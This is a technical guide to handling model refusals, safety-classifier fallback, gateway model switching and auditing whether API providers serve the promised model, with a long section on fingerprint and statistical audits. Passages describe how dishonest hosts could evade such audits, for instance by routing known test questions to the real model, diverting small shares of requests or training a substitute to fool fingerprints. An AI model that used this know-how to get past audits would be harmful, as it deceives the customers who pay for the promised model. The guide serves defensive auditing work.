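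Engineers were wary of fallbacks long before language models. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, describes an outage in about 2001. Amazon's web servers looked up delivery times in a cache, a fast temporary store, and queried the main database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every server then queried the database at once, and it locked up. This took down the whole website and the warehouses, which used the same database. Without the fallback, the website would only have stopped showing delivery times.

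Amazon now almost never uses fallbacks, because fallback code runs so rarely that its bugs stay hidden until something else has gone wrong. Gabrielson also asks why anyone would keep the main method if the backup were more reliable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives a good answer for refusals. The second model can take the request because it is less capable in the restricted field and so less useful to an attacker. An outage is closer to Amazon's case, since many customers may turn to the same second model at once. Retries can pile up too. In a stress test in *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), 100 agents retried at the same fixed interval after a momentary fault, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently.

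### How a refusal reaches the program

When a safety classifier stops a request to a recent Claude model, the API returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, with "stop_reason" set to "refusal". The "stop_details" field holds a category and a readable explanation. Anthropic warns that both can be empty and that the explanation's wording can change, so a program should check only "stop_reason" to detect a refusal.

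The research group could trigger a "reasoning_extraction" refusal by accident. This category is meant to stop people from copying the model's internal reasoning. Suppose the group adds a field called "reasoning" to its JSON record so that reviewers can see why the model counted 210 participants. Anthropic lists such fields among the common causes of this refusal, so the next night, abstracts on every subject could be refused. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the group would have to change its prompt, perhaps to ask for the sentence that contains the number.

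Refusals also come in other forms. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists error code 400 for input that fails validation, and ordinary text for cases where the model itself declines. An apology in place of a JSON record is easy to detect, but if the group forces the output into JSON, the model might decline by leaving every field empty, which looks like an abstract with no data. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), which Anthropic published at the model's launch, describes the model's own refusals as also carrying the "refusal" stop reason, so a program should handle them with or without it.

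Some replies end normally but have no content. Anthropic's sample code for handling stop reasons returns an empty string when a reply has no text. That is harmless in a chat window, but a job that stored plain-text summaries would save a blank one.

### Server-side fallback

Anthropic can retry a refused request on another model within the same API call. To use this test feature, the developer adds a "fallbacks" parameter and a header that turns the feature on. The parameter takes either the word "default", which lets Anthropic pick a model to suit the refusal category, or a list of up to three models for the API to try in order. Anthropic can change which models it picks, so a developer who has tested a particular fallback should name it.

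The choice of fallback models is narrow. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. Opus 5 can fall back only to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 only to Sonnet 5. Claude Haiku 5.5 has no server-side fallback, so its users have to handle refusals in their own code. Anthropic's client library includes middleware, a layer between the program and the API, that handles refusals automatically.

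Only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers server-side fallback. If the requested model is overloaded, over its rate limit (the number of requests a customer may send in a given time) or broken, the API returns the error, so the feature doesn't cover outages. The fallback model also has its own rate limit. If that runs out, the caller gets the original refusal, with a "recommended_model" field that names a model to try directly. Unusually many refusals in one night could therefore use up the fallback model's limit and leave the remaining refused requests unanswered.

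When the fallback works, the reply ends normally. Its "model" field names the model that answered, though the caller cannot verify this. A marker in the content, called a fallback block, shows which model declined, which one took over and the refusal category. The "usage.iterations" list records every attempt.

Sticky routing applies here too. After a fallback, later turns can skip the first model, which avoids paying for an attempt that would probably end in another refusal. Suppose a researcher in a chat tool asks about a dangerous virus, gets an answer from Opus 4.8, and then asks about knee surgery. The second question can go straight to Opus 4.8, although Fable 5 would have answered it. The reply has no fallback block because no model declined that turn, so a program that counts those blocks would miss this turn. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking "usage.iterations" instead, which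 marks the fallback model on both turns.

Anthropic keeps the routing decision for about an hour but does not guarantee this. The API may try the first model again on any turn, so a long conversation can switch back and forth between two models.

### Partial output and the bill

A classifier can also stop a reply partway through. What happens next depends on whether the application uses streaming, which delivers text as the model produces it.

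With streaming on, the caller has already received the part of the answer written before the refusal, so the fallback model continues from there and the finished text comes from two models. The stream's opening event contains the requested model's name, so a program that logs the name at that point records the wrong model. With streaming off, the API drops the partial text and the fallback model answers from the beginning. The research group should leave streaming off so that a single model writes each record.

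If no fallback is set up, the program receives whatever the first model wrote before the classifier stopped it, and Anthropic advises discarding that output. Partial output is dangerous because it can look complete. For example, the output for an abstract that reports two trials might contain a perfect record of the first and nothing for the second.

Refusals in the middle of agent work need more care because the model may have already run a web search or another of the provider's tools. A plain retry would run those tools again, and the provider would charge for them twice. A half-written instruction to a tool is also unusable, so the program should delete it before continuing the conversation.

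Anthropic bills each attempt at the rates of the model that ran it. If a refusal comes partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text already produced. The main token counts in the reply cover only the attempt that produced the answer. In Anthropic's example, the request is 535 tokens for Fable 5, which declines it, and 412 for Opus 4.8, which answers it, so the main count is 412. Anthropic doesn't charge for the refusal in this example because it concerned cybersecurity, but it does charge for biology refusals. If this had been a biology refusal with the same token counts, a program that calculated costs from the main count would miss more than half of the input.

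A developer who switches models also loses the discount on text that the first model had already cached. Anthropic refunds this loss automatically if the developer uses server-side fallback or Anthropic's middleware, except with Haiku 5.5. To get the refund on a hand-written retry, the developer has to send back a token from the refusal within five minutes and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. A nightly job that gathers its refused abstracts and retries them at 5 a.m. would miss the refund for most of them.

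### Refused items in a batch

The nightly job may send its requests as a batch. Anthropic and other providers let customers submit many requests together and collect the results later. This suits 2,000 abstracts that nobody needs before morning, but it makes refusals easier to miss.

In a batch, Anthropic labels a refused item "succeeded" because the API processed it without an error. Suppose the results list 1,995 items as succeeded and 5 as errored. Among the 1,995, a classifier refused 40 and another 9 hit the length limit. A job that calculated its success rate from these labels would report 99.75%, although 54 of the 2,000 abstracts had no usable record.

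Batches have no server-side fallback. If the group copies a working request from its chat tool and leaves in the "fallbacks" parameter, each item that includes it comes back as an error. This failure is at least obvious, since it would affect all 2,000 abstracts.

The group therefore has to sort the results itself:

1. Save the records that ended normally and pass the group's own checks.
2. Send the refused abstracts to the second model, as a new batch or as direct requests, and label the rows with that model's name.
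3. Repeat the cut-off ones with a higher length limit.
4. Retry errors that look temporary, and list the others for a person.

At the end, the job should check that the number of saved records plus the number listed for a person equals the 2,000 it started with. If the totals differ, it should fail closed and report the difference. This check requires no knowledge of medicine or the model, and it would catch any kind of silent loss, including kinds nobody has thought of yet.

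Each ordinary request needs its own fallback setting, because Anthropic has no switch that turns fallback on for a whole account or session. Programs often build requests in several places, such as the main loop, the code that retries after an error, a background worker and a button that regenerates an answer. If the retry code leaves out the setting, the requests most likely to need fallback won't have it. Subagents, the helper models that an agent calls for parts of a task, also need their own setting. When one subagent gets a refusal, only that one moves to the fallback model.

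Building every request in one function that includes the fallback is safer than having each part of the program check a shared "fallback is on" flag. Anthropic advises against such a flag because it can stop matching what the requests contain.

### What to log and when to raise an alarm

The program can't detect refusals from error codes, so it has to save a few fields from each reply, along with the abstract's ID and the name of the model it requested.

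| Field in the reply | What it records | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "model" | The model that produced the answer | The opening event of a stream may name the requested model instead |
| "stop_reason" | Whether the reply ended normally, hit a limit or was a refusal | A refusal followed by a successful fallback counts as a normal ending |
| "stop_details" | The category of a final refusal | The category can be empty |
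| Fallback block | Which model declined, which took over, and the category | Missing when sticky routing skipped the first model |
| "usage.iterations" | Every attempt, with its model and tokens | Lists attempts that Anthropic did not charge for |

Anthropic recommends recording an event for each refusal and each response from a fallback model, and setting an alert on the gap between the two counts. If classifiers refuse 42 requests in a night and the fallback model answers 40, two abstracts have no record.

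The simple version of this alert can miss unanswered refusals. A chat that falls back once and continues for five more turns on the second model produces one refusal and six fallback responses. The five extra responses could cancel out five unanswered refusals elsewhere. A chain of fallbacks causes the opposite error, because two models may decline a request before a third answers it, which produces two refusals but only one fallback response. It is safer to count the requests that at least one model declined and none answered.

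The gap can also be zero on a night when the fallback model handles far more abstracts than usual. If the provider tightens a classifier and 600 of the 2,000 abstracts go to the second model, which answers them all, no records are missing, but 30% of the new ones come from a model that normally handles 2%. The group needs a second alert on the fallback model's share of the work.

### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

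Unnoticed refusals can also distort the results of tests used to choose a model. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) software for running such tests, passes refusals to the scorer by default, like any other output. They usually score zero, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". A developer could then conclude that the model is incapable of a task it had refused to do.

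Crediting a fallback model's answers to the main model can cause a large error. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compares two sets of scores that the testing company Vals AI published for Claude Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model scored 55.56% and dropped from 2nd place to 94th, so Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered about 38% of all the questions. On the company's overall index, the two methods gave 75.14% and 74.92%, so a developer who looked only at the index would have seen no problem.

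The lower score is what a program without a fallback would get, and the higher score is what the two models get together, so neither measures Fable 5 alone. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, came closer to measuring the models separately. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled by itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two sets of tasks were different, so their difficulty may explain some of the gap.

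Inspect's "fail_on_refusal" setting turns each refusal into an error that identifies the model and the refusal category. Used alone, it stops the whole test at the first refusal, so developers normally combine it with a setting that records the failed task and continues. Some agent software catches every error and carries on, which would hide the refusal again.

The other feature records fallbacks. For each one, Inspect saves the model the tester requested, the model that answered and the number of requests involved, and adds these up for each task. A tester can then filter out the tasks in which a second model answered. According to UK AISI, when a fallback succeeds, the API doesn't report why the first model declined, but Anthropic's current documentation shows the refusal category in the fallback block, so the category is worth logging. Inspect's cost estimates leave out early refusals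 when a fallback then answers the request, so they can be lower than the bill.

The research group can apply the idea to its own test set by marking which failures are refusals, because a refused abstract has to go to another model, while better instructions might fix a misread one.

Reruns also matter because classifiers change. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares Fable 5's scores on the company's software engineering tests before Anthropic withdrew the model and after it returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. The overall score fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Scores for building and connecting systems hardly changed, but the score for diagnosing faults from a running system's data fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The model did as well as before on office tasks. Mercor doesn't report how many requests the new classifier sent to Opus 4.8, so its explanation that the classifier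 caused the drop is plausible but unproven. Whatever the cause, a company using Fable 5 to diagnose faults would have got much worse results from a model with the same name.

### Gateways that switch models during an outage

Anthropic's fallback covers refusals but not outages. Gateways handle outages better, but some make a change of model much harder to notice.

| Service | What triggers a change of model | On by default? | How the caller can tell |
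|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's server-side fallback | A refusal by a safety classifier | No | "model" field and "usage.iterations" |
| LiteLLM | Errors that remain after retries | No | Reply headers and the gateway's own logs |
| OpenRouter | Any error, including downtime, rate limits and moderation flags | No | "model" field |
| Cortecs | Timeouts, outages, rate limits and settings that the provider rejects | Yes | Reply headers |

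LiteLLM, a gateway that companies can run themselves, lets developers set separate lists of backup models for requests that are too long, requests that break a content policy, and all other errors. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes two log fields, one for the number of fallback attempts and one for the model that the caller originally requested, so a single search of the log can find every record from a backup model. LiteLLM switches to the content-policy list when it receives an error, but a Claude refusal isn't an error, so developers should test whether their version of LiteLLM catches refusals.

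Cortecs, by contrast, keeps fallback on unless the customer turns it off. If a backup model succeeds, the reply has status 200 and leaves out the earlier error. By default, the backups are older or smaller models from the same family. An example in Cortecs' *Model Fallback* starts with GPT-5.1 and can fall back through three other models to GPT-4o mini, which is far weaker.

Rejected settings are the most worrying trigger for fallback in a background job. Suppose the research group moves to a new model but forgets to delete its old temperature setting, which the new model doesn't accept. A direct call would fail with an error, and somebody would fix it the next morning. A gateway of this kind could instead pass the request to an older model that still accepts the setting. Every record would then come from the older model, with a success code, until somebody read the headers. Cortecs lets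 customers turn off fallback for a request, but they can't turn it off only for rejected settings and keep it for outages.

OpenRouter has a better rule for automatic switching. If one hosting company fails, it tries another that runs the same model, but it changes the model only if the customer has listed alternatives, on the reasoning that only the customer can decide which model answers. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* describes support for Anthropic's "fallbacks" parameter, which OpenRouter converts to its own routing. The same line of code that covers only refusals on Anthropic's API should therefore also cover downtime and rate limits on OpenRouter, which can surprise developers who move code between the two services.

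Pandey and Singh, who work for a gateway company, sort gateway failures into loud ones, which set off ordinary alarms, and silent ones, which return status 200 but damage the content. They argue that silent failures do the most harm because loud ones get fixed. Their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, which is too few to show how common either kind is, but their reasoning fits the Cortecs case. For the nightly job, it is best to turn off model switching at the gateway and make that choice in the job's code, because only the job can label the row.

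### Testing the fallback model

The requests that reach the second model are not a random sample, so it needs its own labelled test on the subjects it will receive. If it gets four of a night's 40 virus abstracts wrong, one in ten of those records is wrong, but the overall failure rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

The fallback also needs regular use. Amazon's remedy for a fallback that hides bugs is to run it all the time, alongside the main method. The nightly job could send the second model every virus abstract that the first model accepted and compare the two records. With 20 such abstracts a night, the group would have 300 comparisons in 15 nights, and a broken setting or an expired password would show up on the first night.

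A fallback test has to run the real fallback code. LiteLLM used to accept a flag that simulated a failure, but its gateway server has ignored the flag since version 1.85.0. An old test that sends the flag and checks only for a reply would still pass, because the main model would answer. LiteLLM now recommends causing a real provider error in a test environment and checking which model replied.

In a conversation, a further problem is that the second model has to continue from text that another model wrote. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect with nine models and 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. They had one model write every turn except the last and another write the last, then compared the result with conversations that the second model had written alone.

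In one benchmark, each turn adds new rules about format and wording, and the final reply must follow all of them. GPT-5 nano's success rate rose by 13 points when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because it copied the stronger model's careful format. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about 8 points worse after GPT-5 nano than after its own text. Of the 72 pairings of different models, 18 showed a statistically significant change, while about four would be expected by chance. In the other benchmark, which asks questions about a passage, the model taking over sometimes kept its predecessor's mistakes even though it could reread the passage at any time.

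The models tested were small or from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. The direction of the switch mattered, so testing a switch from model A to model B reveals little about the reverse. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through the fallback model before relying on it, and logging which model wrote each turn. The nightly job avoids most of this because each abstract is a separate request.

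### The dispute over interchangeable models

Some developers think all this testing is misplaced effort. *The Future Isn't Model Agnostic*, a 2025 essay on the hosting company Fly.io's site, calls the hours its author spent making models easy to swap "a waste of time". Swapping models means rewriting prompts and repeating tests, and users notice that the product feels different. The essay recommends choosing one model and learning its quirks.

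Research on moving prompts between models partly supports this. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned instructions for each of 11 models on a reasoning test and then gave them to the other ten. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and most transfers had no effect or did harm. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports better results on chess puzzles. Tuned prompts raised the average score in 31 of 49 transfers and lowered it in 16. One model's prompt helped all seven other models, but the prompt with the largest gain on its own model made five others worse. A prompt's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

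*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which makes customer service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers 5.3 million questions a month. The company tested 11 candidates. Two could not reliably produce the required XML format, and a third could do so only after the team added examples to the prompt. The team dropped three others because it could not be confident that they were more accurate than the old model, and one because it was slow. Five passed, and the company chose two of them.

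The team then tried to improve the prompt for one of the chosen models, by hand and with two automatic tools. None of the new versions was clearly better, and Casey and colleagues conclude that the old prompt "generalizes surprisingly well across models". Their tests used only 51 questions from the company's own field and 200 from a public set, so they could have missed modest gains.

Both sides are partly right. A good prompt often survives a change of model, but about half of Verint's candidates failed, and nobody could have predicted which ones from their descriptions. The Fly.io essay also accepts, as an exception, that a choice of models matters for infrastructure. Its strongest argument concerns products whose users grow attached to a model's manner. That argument doesn't apply to output such as a participant count.

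Even if the research group uses only one model, it will have to test a replacement about once a year, when that model is retired. The group can do this testing early by setting up one fallback model for refusals and another, from a different provider, for outages, with little extra work.

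## Testing whether the promised model is answering

The research group's logging and fallback code relies on the "model" field in each reply, but whoever sends the reply can write anything there. A changed name is good evidence of a switch, because a provider has little reason to invent one, but an unchanged name is much weaker evidence that the model is the same. This is especially true when the reply comes from a relay, a company that resells access to other companies' models. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) points out that a relay can alter any setting in a request and rewrite the model name and token counts in the reply.

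Asking a model what it is gives little evidence of which model is answering. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open-weight models questions such as "Who are you?", 500 times each. The replies gave at most the model's family and developer. When asked about its size or whether its weights were compressed, a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A host can also add a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA", which made three models from other companies identify themselves correctly much less often.

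### The audit problem

For a prompt x, a model gives every possible reply y some probability. Write P(y | x) for the promised model's probabilities and Q(y | x) for those of whatever the endpoint really runs. Cai and colleagues define an honest endpoint as one where:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x), for every prompt x that the customer might send

The auditor can't see Q directly, so they collect replies from the endpoint and ask whether the promised model could plausibly have produced them.

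The auditor also needs a trusted source of P. They can run their own copy of an open-weight model, or use the maker's API for a closed model sold through a relay. A customer who already calls the maker directly has no more trustworthy source, and can only compare today's replies with older ones.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Text replies and a known score | Compression that barely affects the score; a host that recognises public questions |
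| Two-sample test on text | Text replies from the endpoint and a reference, with the same settings | Diverting a small share of requests; harmless differences in serving software |
| Token probabilities | Log probabilities from the endpoint and a reference | A host that withholds them |
| Behavioural fingerprint | Replies to special questions and a stored reference | Changed settings; a substitute trained to imitate the real model |
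| Hardware attestation | Special hardware and the host's cooperation | A host that does not offer it |

### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores can expose a much weaker substitute, but they rarely expose quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory and money. Cai and colleagues compared five open-weight models with their 8-bit versions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, no model lost more than half a point. On graduate-level science questions, the 8-bit Llama 3 70B scored 33.2% and the original 29.6%, so an auditor who assumed the original would score higher would have misidentified it.

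A substitute model can score about the same as the promised model on one test and much lower on another. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the official API is unavailable. One service's "GPT-4o mini" replied much like the small model Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9% on the science questions, close to the real GPT-4o mini's 44.6%. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and the real GPT-4o mini scored 14.4%.

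A dishonest host can also recognise questions from public benchmarks and send only those to the real model. The research group's own labelled abstracts are harder to recognise.

### Two-sample tests on text

A two-sample test looks for any difference between two sets of replies, whether or not it affects the score. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents one that needs only the text of the replies. The auditor sends 25 prompts to the endpoint and to the reference, and collects about ten replies per prompt from each. The test takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they agree. If both sources run the same model, replies from different sources should agree about as often as replies from the same source. The auditor then shuffles the replies between the two groups many times, recalculating the gap between these two rates of agreement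 each time, to find out how large a gap could arise by chance.

In simulations with 250 replies from each source, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints, run by nine companies, that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The replies from eleven of them were distributed differently from those of Meta's released weights. Replies from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each audit cost at most $1. The results for those endpoints are now dated, but later researchers still use the test for comparison.

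Cai and colleagues found the test easy to defeat. When they replaced 20% of a large model's replies with replies from a compressed version, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate as it would for an endpoint that made no substitutions. They also warn that two honest hosts can return different replies because they use different serving software, so an alarm doesn't prove substitution.

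### Token probabilities

Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest evidence available from software, sensitive enough to reveal compression or a minor version change. The auditor has to allow for small differences, because the same weights give slightly different probabilities on different chips or serving programs. Checking for identical text is not a substitute, because even with random sampling turned off, hosts' replies to 100 prompts never exactly matched those of a local copy.

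This method fails if the host doesn't return log probabilities, and several large providers already don't. Customers of a closed model also can't calculate the expected values, because they don't have the weights.

### Behavioural fingerprints

When asked to pick a random number, language models pick some numbers more often than others, and which ones depends on the model. Miao, Huang and colleagues used this to test relays in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026). They wrote five questions that each require a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. They put each question to a trusted endpoint 1,000 times and stored the counts. An audit then puts each question to the relay 50 times, which takes only 250 requests in total. For each question, a chi-squared test checks whether the relay's counts differ from the stored ones by more than chance would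 explain. The method combines the five results so that a strong result on one question can decide the verdict.

The researchers tried this with 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, covering all 240 ways of selling one under another's name. For the four models they studied most closely, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the stored reference cost between $0.06 and $0.96.

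The test is much less reliable when the relay runs the right model with different settings. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, it wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits. After moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case, it flagged DeepSeek's Flash model at least 99% of the time. A relay that adds one harmless line to every prompt could therefore fail. Miao and colleagues have published the five questions, so a dishonest relay could pass by recognising them and sending them to the real model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), which presents a similar test built from random numbers and strings, cites an experiment in which other researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to fool fingerprint audits.

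### What the shadow API audit found

*Real Money, Fake Models* found 17 shadow APIs in the code behind 187 academic papers and audited 24 endpoints from three of them. It used LLMmap, an older fingerprinting program that compares replies to a set of crafted questions with a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised.

To check the method, the researchers set up three endpoints that served the promised model and three that substituted another. LLMmap wrongly flagged the genuine endpoints in 3% of trials and missed the substitutes in 5%. For Gao and colleagues' test, the rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. At LLMmap's rate, fewer than one of 24 genuine endpoints would be expected to fail by chance, so 11 failures are strong evidence that something was wrong.

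The 11 failures are weaker evidence of what was wrong. The fingerprints of two services' "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but on competition mathematics they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up with the advertised model on standard tests. It seems more likely that the fingerprint misidentified the substitute, or that the services diverted only some of the requests. Four of the failures also matched a larger or newer model than the advertised one, which a service cheating its customers would have little reason to use.

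An endpoint's price did not predict how much accuracy it lost. Anonymous operators ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. A group that publishes results from such a service can't be sure which model produced them, and may be unable to repeat the work.

### Hardware attestation

The methods so far infer the model from its behaviour, whereas attestation checks the software and weights on the host's machine. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change. The hardware calculates and signs a checksum of the program and weights loaded there, which the customer compares with a published value. A customer who trusts the hardware's manufacturer no longer has to trust the host.

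Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one Nvidia H100 chip running Llama 3 8B. With 64 requests at once, the protected version produced 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to return the first token. Speed is therefore a minor obstacle, but the host also has to buy suitable hardware and offer attestation, and somebody has to publish checksums for the weights and for serving software that outsiders can inspect.

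Attestation would stop a host from secretly substituting a model, even for only some requests. It would not have prevented the 2025 sampling fault in Claude, because the code that a provider means to run can itself be faulty.

### Fraud, compression, settings and faults

An audit that finds a difference doesn't show why it exists. The host may be cheating, or it may have compressed the model, used different settings or installed it badly. A customer can usually narrow down the cause but can't prove intent from replies alone.

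Changing a model's settings can do more damage than changing the model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8%, while the same model on three shadow APIs averaged 37%. Its fingerprint matched on all three, so a customer who checked only the model's identity would have approved them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues think the services may have run the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. Some settings changes are documented, as with gateways that treat the two highest reasoning settings as "high".

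Differences between legitimate hosts are common too. OpenRouter lets customers choose which company runs an open-weight model, and Zhang, Zhang and Qin sent the same questions to one such model at several of these companies. They could tell the hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs, and they attribute the differences to compression and low-level variation in the calculations. OpenRouter can switch hosts after a failure, so the group could get a slightly different model under the same name. *Model Equality Testing* links in its footnotes to several earlier online threads where users complained about such problems.

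Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi models, publishes a test that sends the same requests to outside hosts and to its own API, then compares the resulting tool calls. Tool calls are the structured instructions a model uses to run other software. The test can reveal a faulty installation that would go unnoticed in ordinary conversation, because one misplaced bracket can make a tool call unusable.

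A statistical difference between hosts may not matter for a particular job. Gao and colleagues found that the measured distance between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in the gap in their accuracy on a set of programming problems. The research group should pin one host, ask whether it compresses the model, and run the group's labelled abstracts there. If the resulting records are as accurate as before, the group can accept a compressed model, though it may want to pay less for it.

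### Auditing the reasoning effort

A relay can also serve the right model at a lower reasoning effort than the customer paid for. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhang and Liu published a way to check for this. The auditor compares the relay with itself, so the check needs no outside reference.

The auditor generates a fresh puzzle with a definite answer, such as finding a winning move in the game of Nim, and sends it to the relay twice, in random order, once at the paid effort level and once at a low one. The auditor then compares the two replies, discarding ties. If the relay secretly runs both requests at the same effort, each reply is equally likely to be better. If it uses the requested levels, the reply at the paid level should be better more often.

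To decide when the paid reply has won often enough, the method imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and always bets a fraction f of it on the paid reply. Each win multiplies the money by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. Nobody knows the best f in advance, so the method averages over all of them. After s wins in d decided pairs, the evidence is:

E = ∫₀¹ (1 + f)^s (1 − f)^(d − s) df

If the relay is cheating, the bet is fair and the expected value of E stays at 1, so the chance that E ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check E after every pair and certify the relay as soon as E reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of certifying a cheating relay. Six straight wins give E = 18.1 and seven give 31.9, so if every bet wins, the auditor can certify the relay after seven pairs, or 14 requests.

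The researchers tried this test on a relay they controlled. The test certified every honest service and wrongly certified 3.7% of the downgraded ones. It worked for 20 of 27 models. One certification cost between $0.001 and $3.70, and no more than $0.20 for 13 of the models. The seven models it didn't work for included some of the strongest. GPT-6 Astra did as well at low effort as at high effort on nearly everything the researchers could score automatically. Claude Fable 5.2 showed a difference only on puzzles so long that an audit would have cost more than $10.

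Twenty of 89 audits on seven commercial relays failed, and six of the relays had at least one failure. The method classed nine failures as downgrades and 11 as upgrades, in which the relay ran low-effort requests at a higher effort. Customers who pay by the token are charged for the extra reasoning. On one relay, a low-effort request cost about five times as much as on a relay that followed the effort setting.

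Some of the failures are convincing. On one relay, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.07 at the paid effort and 0.05 at the low one, when the expected scores were 0.94 and 0.06. Others could be bad luck. On another relay, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.90 and 0.72, close to the expected 0.95 and 0.67, but the method still recorded an upgrade because the evidence hadn't reached 20 before the audit ran out of pairs. Certification shows only that the paid effort beat the low one, so a relay that lowered "max" to "high" might still pass.

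### When only some requests are diverted

A host can reduce its risk of being caught by diverting only some requests. If it sends a fraction q of them to a substitute with reply probabilities R, the customer receives a mixture:

Q = (1 − q)P + qR, so Q − P = q(R − P)

If a provider sends only a fraction q of requests to a substitute model, any average the auditor measures shifts q times as far as it would under full substitution. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of replies, so detecting this smaller shift takes about 1/q² times as many replies.

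Suppose the auditor asks for a number from 1 to 10. The promised model answers 7 in half of its replies and the substitute in 30%. The sample-size formula given earlier, with 5% false alarms and 80% power, gives these figures:

| Share of requests diverted | Replies that answer 7 | Replies needed from each source |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | about 90 |
| 30% | 44% | about 1,080 |
| 10% | 48% | about 9,800 |
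| 1% | 49.8% | about 980,000 |

Diverting 10% of requests therefore raises the cost of detection about a hundredfold.

The auditor can get by with far fewer requests by finding a question that the substitute sometimes answers in a way the real model almost never does. Zhang, Zhang and Qin call such an answer a tell. If the host diverts a fraction q of requests and the substitute gives a tell in a fraction t of its replies, each request has a probability qt of producing one, and about 3/(qt) requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With t = 20%, that is 15 requests under full substitution and 150 when the host diverts 10%. The number of requests needed now grows as 1/q instead of 1/q².

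This test requires knowing how rarely the real model gives the telltale answer. If one such answer in 150 replies is enough to raise an alarm, and the auditor wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the real model must give that answer less than once in 3,000 replies. Confirming this takes about 9,000 replies from the real model, none containing the telltale answer. The auditor can reuse these replies until the model changes.

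In tests with real models from OpenRouter, diversions of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% typically took about 64, 32, 16 and 8 requests, respectively, to distinguish from honest service. The paper's practical audit controls false alarms more strictly and is less sensitive. With 80 requests, it caught a 30% diversion 85% of the time and wrongly flagged honest endpoints 1.7% of the time. These results leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, mostly close relatives, which the method could not separate well. A compressed copy of the same model is also a close relative, so it is safer to plan with the 1/q² rule.

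The research group may also want to know what share of its requests the host diverted. In simulations by Miao and colleagues in which half the traffic went to the substitute, estimates of that share had a typical error of 6 percentage points with 250 requests and less than 2 points with 2,500.

All this arithmetic assumes that the host chooses at random which requests go to the substitute. A host that used the substitute only when its servers were busy, or only for long prompts, would pass an audit of short questions sent at noon, however many there were. With sticky routing, 250 questions sent in one minute might all reach the same server. The group should send its test requests during the nightly job and spread them over several hours.

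A small diversion also does less harm, at least on average. If a substitute gets 10% of records wrong where the promised model gets 2% wrong, diverting a tenth of the abstracts adds about 16 wrong records a night. The group may decide to accept a diversion too small to detect.

### A canary-test schedule

A canary test is a fixed set of requests that a developer repeats on a schedule to detect a change in the model. It compares an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones, so it also works for a customer who calls the model's maker directly. It can't show that the endpoint served the promised model to begin with, so anyone who buys through a relay should first audit the relay against the maker's API.

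| When | What to send | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every night, spread through the job | 50 abstracts with known answers | A large drop in accuracy |
| Every night, spread through the job | Five multiple-choice questions, 50 times each | A different model or changed settings |
| Every week | The same 250 questions to a trusted reference, if there is one | Whether a change began with the model's maker or with the host |
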